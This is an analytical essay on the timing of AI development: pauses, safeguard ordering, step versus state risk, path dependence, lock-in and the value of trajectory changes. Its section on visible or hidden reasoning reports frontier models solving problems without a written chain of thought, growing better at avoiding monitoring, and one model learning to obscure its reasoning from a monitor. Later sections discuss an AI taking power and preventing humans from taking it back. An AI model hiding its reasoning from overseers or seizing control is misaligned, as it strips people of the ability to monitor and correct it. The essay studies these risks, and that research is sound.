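Even if all important capabilities will arrive eventually, the order and speed of their arrival could affect how much harm they do. A vaccine that arrives a year before a pandemic can save far more lives than the same vaccine arriving a year after it. The delays that AI companies offered in 2026 would last weeks or months, and their value depends on what people finish in that time.

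### Putting safeguards first

Bostrom set out the principle of differential technological development in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Betz (2017) restates it in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's main arguments, as the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies.

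Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). The paper's first version recommends using "risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". A funder taking this approach would decide whether reliable screening of DNA orders should come before cheap DNA synthesis, without having to decide whether cheap synthesis is good or bad overall. In a forum post about the paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they also see merit in counting methods and institutions as technology, which would include treaty inspections.

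They describe three kinds of helpful technology, for which Sandberg gives examples:

- *Safety technologies* change the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, the United States fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from using the weapon.
- *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm without changing the basic technology. Seat belts protect people in a crash, but the car still works in the same way.
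- *Substitute technologies* do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal power.

The locks on nuclear weapons also show what can go wrong when a safeguard comes late. Military officers resented them, the armed forces were slow to adopt them, and somebody may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often achieve little if engineers add them after the rest of a project is settled.

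He illustrates the importance of order with an alternative history of medicine. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, since records of smallpox inoculation in China go back to 1549 and the practice may be centuries older. He thinks that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Someone would also have had to take them across the Atlantic and offer them to people whom Europeans were conquering. Spain eventually did this after Edward Jenner published his smallpox vaccine in 1798, but its expedition to the American colonies didn't set out until 1803, about three centuries after the first epidemics.

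Sandberg also imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, and so might have had settlements on other planets before a nuclear war was possible. This example is less convincing because people have had space rockets for nearly 70 years without founding a settlement. Nuclear weapons would have had to come long after rockets.

The US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to switch to quantum-safe encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break nearly all of today's encryption. They need to finish well before that, because an eavesdropper can record a message now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. A message that has to stay secret for 20 years needs the new encryption 20 years before that computer exists.

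Speeding up a safeguard is often easier than slowing down a danger, because it doesn't require everyone to agree. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one willing funder can be enough to get a useful project started. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Spending can make a technology arrive much sooner. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each saved a decade or more, though each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Spending also sped up solar power. The price of a solar module falls about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. People who paid for expensive early panels therefore helped clean energy compete with fossil fuels sooner. This still took decades, which is discouraging for anyone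 who needs a safeguard for AI within a few years.

### When a delay helps

Suppose AI becomes dangerous four years before adequate safeguards are ready, and each year in between carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those years is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Moving either date changes it as follows:

| Change | Years without safeguards | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18.5% |
| AI arrives two years later | 2 | 9.8% |
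| Safeguards arrive two years earlier | 2 | 9.8% |
| AI arrives two years later, safeguards one year later | 3 | 14.3% |
| Both arrive two years later | 4 | 18.5% |

A delay therefore reduces the risk only if work on safeguards continues during it. This is essentially why Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. If good safeguards depend on experiments with more capable models, a pause in 2023 would have delayed the safeguards about as much as the AI. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that a delay now would be far more useful.

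He is probably right about much of alignment research, but work on other safeguards didn't need powerful models. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 designing inspections of data centres or passing laws on outside testing, and companies could have improved the security of their model weights. His argument also doesn't establish when a pause should begin. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so someone could always use his argument to put off a pause until the models are too dangerous to experiment on.

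As Betz reconstructs it, *Superintelligence* makes a related argument for starting research early. Society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts earlier takes longer because it begins with less advanced tools. If starting ten years earlier made superintelligence arrive only five years earlier, society would gain five years of serious preparation. The argument holds only if people use the extra years to prepare. Since 2022, governments have set up AI safety institutes, but investors have also put enormous sums into making AI more capable.

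### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Forethought's worry about *AI 2040* was that chips and knowledge accumulated during a pause would help a cheater. Even if nobody cheats, those chips and that knowledge could make progress jump when the pause ends. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years, but factories keep making chips and companies keep building data centres. If the computing power available for the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, its recent rate, developers would end the pause with 25 times as much, as well as better algorithms. They could skip the intermediate models and soon train one about as capable as if there had been no pause. The two-year pause might then delay dangerous AI by only three months.

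Skipping the intermediate models could make the pause harmful. If researchers need those models to develop safeguards, the pause delays the safeguards by two years but dangerous AI by only three months. In the example above, the period without safeguards would grow from 4 years to 5.75, and the total risk would rise from 18.5% to 25.5%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

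How much hardware piles up depends on what the pause covers. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, although they would still want some to serve existing customers. A limit on new data centres would prevent much of this buildup. Governments could also raise the cap on training in small steps, so that developers had to build and study the intermediate models. This requires someone to still control the cap when the pause ends, so the objection is strongest if the pause ends because a treaty collapses or a new government cancels it. The objection is weaker against a slowdown, because developers keep training new models and researchers keep learning from them.

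Bostrom favors a late pause because, for many settings of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could study the system they need to make safe. But the plan works only if the leading developer can stop without a rival overtaking it and researchers can contain the system while they study it.

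### The danger of waiting

Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which grow with the time spent in a condition, from *step risks*, which come from making a transition. A nuclear-armed world faces a state risk, since each year brings another chance of war. Launching the first superintelligence is a step risk. Ord calls step risks *transition risks* (*a simple model of agi deployment risk*, Binder, 2021). The example with the 5% yearly risk treats dangerous AI as a state risk. If most of the danger comes from a single transition, the outcome depends mainly on how well prepared people are when they make it.

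The distinction leads to an argument for haste. Sandberg describes the view that safe superintelligence could detect and solve problems with biotechnology, nanotechnology and nearly any other global risk. If so, every year without it is another year of exposure to those risks, so developers should be careful but quick. Bostrom compares the situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

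A simple model shows how these risks trade off. Let *P*(*t*) be the step risk if people launch superintelligence after *t* years, and *m* the yearly risk from other dangers, which a successful launch would remove. The chance of surviving both is e^(−*mt*)(1 − *P*(*t*)). This chance is highest when −*P*′(*t*) = *m*(1 − *P*(*t*)), the same condition Bostrom attributes to Binder's model. When the step risk is small, this is close to Carlsmith's comparison, which favors waiting until another year would reduce the step risk by less than that year's risk from everything else.

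If the step risk starts at 20%, the best waiting times are:

| Time for the step risk to halve | Best wait if other dangers are 0.1% a year | Best wait if other dangers are 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 24 years | 8 years |
| 20 years | 57 years | None |

When the risk from other dangers is 1% a year, the best wait is longest if safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very fast, a short wait provides most of the benefit, and if it improves very slowly, waiting is not worth the exposure to those other dangers. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a more detailed model that counts only the interests of people who are already alive. When the risk from other dangers is 0.1% a year, the rough figure Carlsmith uses, waiting for decades can be worthwhile if the only aim is for humanity to survive.

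The case for haste therefore depends on how large the other dangers are and how much superintelligence would reduce them. Bostrom expects these dangers to grow as other powerful technologies appear. But Sandberg warns that superintelligence might be unable to handle some of them and could introduce new ones. People are much more intelligent than most animals but still invent technologies they can't handle well. Less powerful AI might also reduce some dangers, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines, which would make it safer to wait for superintelligence.

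In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner made a broader case for speed, which Bostrom summarizes. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it can build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster economic growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises near-term risk. The argument works best for state risks. If each new invention carries its own risk, as in Bostrom's urn, faster growth doesn't reduce the number of dangerous inventions and leaves less time to prepare for each one.

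### Tools or autonomous agents

People might also reduce the risk by choosing a different kind of AI, such as tools that assist workers instead of agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues expect agents to win whatever people choose, but Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that the choice is still open. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI that serves individual users, so he and Barnett's group both have a commercial interest in the dispute.

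Drago denies that an invention has to lead to its most efficient use. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but he points out that wheelbarrows and handcarts don't need them. He also thinks investment can make a weaker alternative competitive, as it did with solar power. Workers who fear replacement would pay for tools that keep them competitive, and companies with millions of such customers could improve their products quickly. He favours AI loyal to a single user, and powerful but narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks people need to build this market soon, while workers still have money to spend.

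The wheel example suggests that societies don't always find the best use of what they know, but Mesoamericans had no contact with rivals who used carts, whereas AI companies compete with each other constantly. The price of agents should also fall as companies sell more of them, so a learning curve doesn't favour tools unless people buy many more tools than agents. Drago could still dismiss agents as unreliable in 2025, but by December 2026 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) described frontier systems as increasingly working as agents on long tasks with growing autonomy.

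This is roughly what Barnett and colleagues predicted, though it doesn't show that agents were inevitable, since companies spent heavily on making them work. Narrow systems seem the most promising part of Drago's proposal. A system that predicts protein shapes is valuable even though it can't run a company, and a government could allow it while restricting general-purpose agents. But narrow systems can't replace agents in every job, so buyers would still have a reason to want both.

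### Visible or hidden reasoning

Developers may have more control over whether people can read an AI system's reasoning. Many models write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a problem before answering. People or other AI systems can check this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) thought the ability to make these checks might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

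In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that frontier models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues say some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Previously tested models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

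*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough independent estimate of 15 to 40 minutes on a different set of tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra came out in September 2026, so anyone who used that forecast to schedule work on other ways of monitoring AI would have been years late.

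Part of this change is a by-product of making models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their perplexity falls (that is, as they get better at predicting text). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. A developer would find it hard to avoid the effect without giving up some general capability.

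Other causes, such as a model's architecture, are more clearly a matter of choice. OpenAI also finds that some architectural changes improve hidden reasoning. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before producing the next piece of text.

Developers can also train models to make their written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought contains information about its eventual output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. This is good evidence that developers can recover some visibility into a model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that they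 can stop a very capable model from doing important reasoning outside its chain of thought.

Competition makes it harder for developers to choose visible reasoning if hidden reasoning works better. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra performs better but is also better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 warning about fragility and has since warned against a race that leads to AI that can't be monitored, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for AI asks developers to report to the EU's AI Office on how well their models can be monitored. These reports should help regulators notice a decline, but developers would still have a commercial reason to allow it.

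A limit on capability shared by all developers might help. Altman and Brockman have mentioned perplexity as a measure of progress. Because perplexity is also linked to hidden reasoning, setting a minimum for it would restrain both progress and hidden reasoning. Developers could still get around part of the limit by changing their models' architecture, so regulators would also need to test how well models reason without writing anything down.

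### Predicting which technologies are dangerous

Anyone who tries to change the order in which technologies are developed has to predict their effects, and experts can be badly wrong. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber. Hiram Maxim made the opposite mistake when he said his machine gun would make war impossible.

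Sandberg replies that prediction is often, but not always, unreliable. It is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built an atomic bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Steady trends also help. For example, the falling cost of reading DNA suggests that people will eventually find it almost impossible to keep their genomes private. If a technology spreads slowly, people can also learn from early accidents, as they did with cars.

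The effects of AI are harder to predict because it has so many uses. People can still see, without predicting them all, that stolen model weights would be dangerous or that a reliable way to detect deception would help. Sandberg thinks people often agree more about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good overall. A mistaken investment in a safeguard usually wastes only money, though some safeguards are dangerous themselves. For example, researchers have proposed vaccines that spread between animals like a virus, which could protect wildlife cheaply but would be hard to recall.

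### When safety research speeds up the danger

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from alignment research. It made chatbots much more useful, which helped attract customers and investment. Work on making agents reliably follow instructions could have the same effect, since reliable agents are easier to sell.

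Such research can still reduce the risk if it brings safeguards forward by more than dangerous AI. If a project makes safeguards arrive a year earlier and dangerous AI three months earlier, the four-year gap in the example shrinks to 3.25 years and the total risk falls from 18.5% to 15.4%. If the project instead brings dangerous AI forward by a year and safeguards by three months, the risk rises to 21.6%. Researchers can rarely measure these effects, but they can favour work that does little to improve a model, such as protecting its weights from theft or checking whether a company keeps its promises.

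Lower risk can also encourage people to act sooner. Binder points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company would refuse to launch a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe but would accept 10%. A technique that halved the risk would lead it to launch, exposing the world to a 10% risk that it would otherwise have avoided for the time being. A regulator could prevent this by setting a lower limit on risk, if it could estimate the risk well enough to enforce the limit.

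## Whether early choices persist or wash out

If Bostrom's conjecture is true, civilizations that develop technologies in different orders will eventually have the same capabilities, so it is not obvious that the order matters in the long run. Sandberg thinks early events would then affect a society's technology only temporarily. Having vaccines before ocean-going ships could have saved millions of lives, but medicine a thousand years later might be no different.

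Two civilizations with the same capabilities can be very different. Both might have AI systems that can run a whole economy, but in one a single person might own them all, while in the other everybody shares control. Some paths also end in extinction before anyone obtains the remaining capabilities. The path could therefore have permanent effects on survival, values, institutions or ownership, even if it has none on capabilities. That depends on whether early differences grow, persist or fade.

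### How accidents can decide an outcome

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The first few draws affect the final share of red most, although they are pure chance. The expected final share always equals the current share, which starts at 1/2. A first red draw raises it to 2/3, because the urn then contains two red balls and one blue, and a second raises it to 3/4. If the first hundred draws split evenly, the urn has 51 balls of each colour, and one more red draw raises the expected share only from 50% to 50.5%. By then, there is about a 95% chance that the final share will be within ten percentage points of the current one.

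If each ball drawn instead goes back with one of the other colour, the share of red approaches one half whatever the first draws are. Technological capabilities seem to behave more like this, since a neglected technology tends to get cheaper to develop until somebody does it. But competition between designs can behave like the original urn.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied markets with increasing returns, in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical example. At the start, technology A is worth 10 to some buyers and technology B is worth 8. For the other buyers, the values are reversed. Every ten sales of a technology raise its value by 1 for everyone. Once A is more than 20 sales ahead, even buyers who initially preferred B do better with A, so everyone buys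 A from then on.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that if each new buyer is equally likely to be of either type, one technology always wins eventually, and the order in which buyers arrive determines which one. With Puffert's numbers, one technology wins after 441 sales on average. Each starts with an even chance of winning, but if A happens to get 10 sales ahead, its chance rises to about 74%.

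The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with every ten sales, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Each buyer in turn chooses A, so B never reaches the 30 or so sales after which it would be worth more than A with the same number of sales. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and make a profit later. Puffert replies that this requires people to know in advance how good B will become, which they rarely do with a new technology.

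### Typewriters and railways

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example of path dependence. David argued that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. By the time August Dvorak introduced a supposedly better layout in the 1930s, hardly anyone would switch. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the layout's reputation were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at only 2% to 6%.

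In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) deny that QWERTY was an accident. The early machines had metal typebars that hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam. They cite a count of how often letters with neighbouring typebars appear side by side in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. This happens 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. So QWERTY was an excellent design for those early machines.

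This is strong evidence against an accidental origin, but it doesn't explain why people still use the layout on keyboards that have no typebars. Galbraith and Kay suggest that QWERTY may have lasted for reasons other than path dependence. Yet in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay had read his earlier evidence as strong support for David and Arthur. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Path dependence in Puffert's sense requires only that past outcomes still have an influence that present conditions don't explain. It doesn't require an accident or a bad result.

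Railway gauge is a clearer case. The engineer George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Most engineers have since favoured something broader, but new lines have to connect with old ones, so more than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. This arbitrary choice persisted, but it didn't prevent anyone from building trains that travel at 300 km/h.

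Neither standard railway gauge nor the QWERTY keyboard has lasted much more than two centuries, and people can undo such choices if they coordinate. In 1886, railways across the American South moved one rail inwards on thousands of miles of track in about two days. For an effect to last many thousands of years, reversing it would have to be much harder than moving rails or retraining typists.

### How AI could make institutions last

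In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could provide that protection. His argument has four main steps:

1. Some people who gain power will try to keep it or to make their values permanent, as rulers often have.
2. Past rulers failed partly because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. AI could remove these limits.
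3. Advanced technology could also reduce the shocks that used to bring regimes down, such as revolts, natural disasters, foreign rivals and new inventions.
4. So the people in power when this technology arrives could shape the future for as long as civilization lasts.

The second step draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how a government could preserve a constitution. The government would train an AI system to understand and enforce the text, and design all military and police robots to obey it. It would store copies of the system in several places so that no single disaster could destroy it. If a working copy might have drifted from its goals, the government would reload the original to check that copy. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

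There are other ways to get a similar result. A dictator could live indefinitely or train a close imitation of himself. Most future beings may be AI systems, and their designers could make them sincerely support the regime, so the regime would not need to watch them. Two rival countries could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

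The third step uses Bostrom's conjecture as a reason to think that the path matters. New technologies have upset many existing regimes, but once people have obtained every important capability, no new invention will be left to upset the regime then in power. Different paths could therefore lead to the same capabilities but permanently different institutions.

A government would not need all these powers at the start. It might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 35% chance of lasting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the chance started at 10% and halved each period, it would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

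The argument's weakest premise is that people can build an AI system that reliably enforces what they intend. Companies can't yet guarantee this even for their current models. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a release because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Checking a working copy against the original would reveal drift but not a fault that the original already had. The constitution would also have to cover situations its writers never imagined. A system that interpreted it very literally might enforce it with disastrous results, and one that interpreted it more flexibly could gradually change its meaning.

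The rulers also have to keep out rivals. They could do this if one country or alliance dominated the world, or if defence became permanently easier than attack. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be easy to defend, so whoever settled them first could keep them. But earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were all temporary. Even a secure dictator might change his mind or give up power.

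In *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail. It makes a good case that very durable institutions are possible, but it is much less clear how likely they are. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover, but this is a personal judgement.

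### The case for washing out

Most effects of past decisions have faded, and critics of long-term planning expect the effects of present decisions to fade too. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this by assuming a constant yearly chance *r* that some later event will cancel an effect. The effect then has an e^(−*rt*) chance of remaining after *t* years and lasts 1/*r* years on average.

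| Yearly chance of cancellation | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | Under 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% | 90% |

An effect can end because the change is reversed or because the same change would have happened by then anyway. Suppose reformers win a law that has a 0.1% chance of repeal each year. If they had lost, someone else would have had a 2% chance each year of winning the same law. Their effort then makes a difference for only about 48 years on average. For an effect to last, both the new state of affairs and the alternative must be stable.

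People who think most effects wash out often make an exception for extinction, but MacAskill doubts that it is so different. He thinks another species would probably build a civilization eventually if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody on Earth did. Preventing extinction might then mainly affect who lives here in the distant future.

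Tarsney also estimates how durable an effect must be to outweigh present benefits. He compares spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on health programmes in poor countries, using cautious assumptions about how much the money would reduce the risk of extinction. If people settle other star systems, preventing extinction does more expected good when *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If they stay on Earth, *r* must be below about 1 in 83 million a year.

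But nobody knows what *r* is, and this uncertainty increases the effect's expected duration. If there is a 90% chance that *r* is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%, the effect lasts 1,090 years on average, and the 0.01% case contributes more than 90% of that. The argument about AI therefore needs only a reasonable chance that *r* is very low, even if lock-in is unlikely. If that chance is tiny, though, the argument relies on a very improbable but enormous benefit, which Tarsney recognizes as a serious objection.

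People also have to be able to predict an effect before they can aim for it. The first draw from the urn has a lasting influence, and a person who could choose it would know which colour it favoured, but people making choices in history often can't tell what the lasting effects will be. Tarsney notes that forecasts get worse over longer periods, and that it is hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead.

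Values might also converge. Assadi considers three possible reasons in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Many moral disagreements may really be about facts, which better evidence could settle. There may be objective moral truths that people will eventually discover. Or people may reach similar conclusions if they reflect on their values carefully enough. Early values would then matter little, as in the urn that always returns to one half. But convergence requires people to remain free to reflect and change their minds for long enough, and a regime that designed its citizens' beliefs could prevent that.

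### Competition instead of choice

Early choices could also wash out because competition overrides them. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The historical model is farming, which spread even though it made people less healthy. Farmers could feed more people than hunter-gatherers from the same land and so tended to win fights over it.

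Competition might shape digital minds in the same way. If people could copy and modify them easily, the versions that worked hardest would multiply, and any trait that didn't help them compete, perhaps even consciousness, might disappear. In space, settlers who used resources only to reproduce and expand might displace those who used them for anything else. Even if somebody later stopped the competition, it would already have changed the values of whoever decided what to do next.

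Some political constitutions and many features of religions have lasted for centuries without an obvious competitive advantage. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and so far they have survived. Assadi gives two reasons why inefficient customs may persist unusually easily today. Most people now live well above subsistence, so societies can survive despite such customs. Technology also changes too fast for competition to eliminate every custom that is a disadvantage at a given level of technology. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to do so. A complete set of capabilities would therefore help preserve a regime without rivals, but it could also help competition wear down the values of a regime that had rivals.

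Assadi describes three conditions that could each make an evolutionary future avoidable:

- *A world government* could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- *Strong multilateral coordination* could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves.
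- *A strong defensive advantage* would let a group ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, hunter-gatherers there did not have to compete with farmers.

If competition always prevails when none of these three conditions holds, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that, if both fail, there is also no strong defensive advantage. The chance that competition determines the future would then be at least 21%, provided that humanity avoids extinction and an AI takeover. For that chance to fall below 1%, each condition would need almost an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones failed.

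AI might make coordination easier by helping with negotiations or enforcing treaties, but it might also make deception easier. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly accept fake warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. Rivals who built a treaty-enforcing machine together would have to worry about the same kind of trick.

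All three conditions would also help early choices last. A world government strong enough to stop harmful competition could become a permanent tyranny, and a defensive advantage would protect bad regimes as well as good ones. Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be a more promising goal than world government. It seems safer because no single ruler could take it over, but closely coordinated governments could still agree to keep themselves in power.

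### Which effects of AI could last

Early choices are most likely to have a lasting effect if they affect whether people keep control of AI. An AI system that took power would have reason to prevent anyone from taking it back, and it could use the same backups and copies that would protect a human regime. The order and speed of development matter because they affect how much safety work people finish before they build a system that could take power.

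If people do keep control, the next best candidate for an early choice that persists is how widely they share power when AI becomes able to replace soldiers, police and officials. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. A ruler with AI that reliably followed orders would no longer face that constraint, and could start securing their power from one period to the next. This would be harder for a single ruler to do if several institutions controlled these systems and could check each other.

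The goals that developers give to the first very capable AI systems could also last, especially if each generation trains the next. Those goals would then spread like colours in the original urn, because each system would help produce more systems like itself. Human developers could break this pattern by testing every generation against independent standards and correcting it. So the rules for changing an AI system's goals may matter more than the exact goals it starts with.

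Early rules and technical standards are less likely to last, though Sandberg notes that the first technology to arrive can influence regulation, public attitudes and investment for a long time. The first law requiring outside evaluators inside AI companies might become a model for other countries, but later governments could repeal it. Which company has the best model in a particular year probably matters even less, unless its lead lets it take control. A six-week delay in training would have lasting effects only if it changed something durable, for instance by giving researchers time to find a flaw that would otherwise have led to a loss of control.

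## How much a change of trajectory is worth

A permanent change to humanity's trajectory can be worth very little. For example, if people reached every stage of the future a year early but also died out a year early, nearly everything that was going to happen would still happen. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2025), Toby Ord proposes a way to compare such changes with each other and with preventing extinction. He starts from a curve *v*(*t*), the value that humanity produces per unit of time at time *t*. If humanity ends at time *τ*, the value of its future is the area under the curve up to that point, *V* = ∫*v*(*t*)d*t*, and a change of trajectory is worth the area between the old curve and the new one.

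Ord leaves open what counts as value. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve at a given moment would be total happiness minus total suffering. Others could include knowledge or art, or subtract something for inequality.

As an example, suppose that humanity has ten centuries left and that *v*(*t*) = *t*, with time in centuries. The curve is a straight line from 0 today to 10 at the end, and the area under it is a triangle worth *V* = 50. (Starting at zero keeps the arithmetic simple and isn't meant as a verdict on the present.)

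Ord defines four idealized changes:

- An *advancement* moves the whole curve earlier, so that people reach each level sooner by the same amount of time.
- A *speed-up* compresses the curve, so that people get further ahead of schedule as time goes on.
- A *gain* adds a fixed amount of value at every moment.
- An *enhancement* multiplies the value of every moment by the same factor.

| Change | New curve | Total if the end date stays fixed | Total if the end comes sooner too |
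|---|---|---|---|
| None | *t* | 50 | |
| Advancement of one century | *t* + 1 | 60 | 49.5 |
| Speed-up of 10% | 1.1*t* | 55 | 45.5 |
| Gain of 1 | *t* + 1 | 60 | Does not apply |
| Enhancement of 10% | 1.1*t* | 55 | Does not apply |

If an advancement of a century leaves the end date fixed, people skip the first century, worth 0.5, and get an extra one at the end, worth 10.5 if the line keeps rising. If the end also comes a century sooner, they only lose the 0.5. Here the gain is worth as much as the advancement, and the enhancement as much as the speed-up, only because the curve is a straight line from zero.

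Cutting the risk of immediate extinction by ten percentage points, say from 10% to nothing, raises the expected total from 45 to 50. This is worth 5, the same as making every moment 10% better in a world that is certain to survive. (In a world that still faced the 10% risk, the enhancement would be worth only 4.5.)

Ord warns that many apparent gains and enhancements are advancements. A scientific discovery may benefit everyone who lives after it, but if somebody else would have made it 20 years later, the discoverer has contributed only those 20 years. If Bostrom's completion conjecture is true, this applies to every important capability, so inventing one early can't be a permanent gain in itself. Ord suggests that better candidates for lasting changes are saving something irreplaceable, such as a species, and improving humanity's values before they become locked in. Preventing human extinction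 also qualifies, because nobody could reverse the extinction.

### Whether faster progress brings the end closer

The usual case for faster progress is that life has been getting better, so reaching each stage sooner makes life better at every later date. In the example, this advancement raises the total from 50 to 60. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), objects that this argument assumes a fixed end date. He compares the alternative, in which the end also comes sooner, to skipping an early song on an album where each song is better than the last. You get to the best songs sooner, but you hear the same album minus one good song.

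The timing of some possible endings does not depend on human progress, such as an asteroid impact or the death of the sun. Others would probably come sooner if progress were faster, such as a war fought with weapons not yet invented, or the exhaustion of some vital resource. We cannot work out which kind of ending to expect from historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives, however detailed. Ord thinks economists tend to miss the problem because their models often let progress continue forever. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year borrows its benefits from the next and the debt never comes due.

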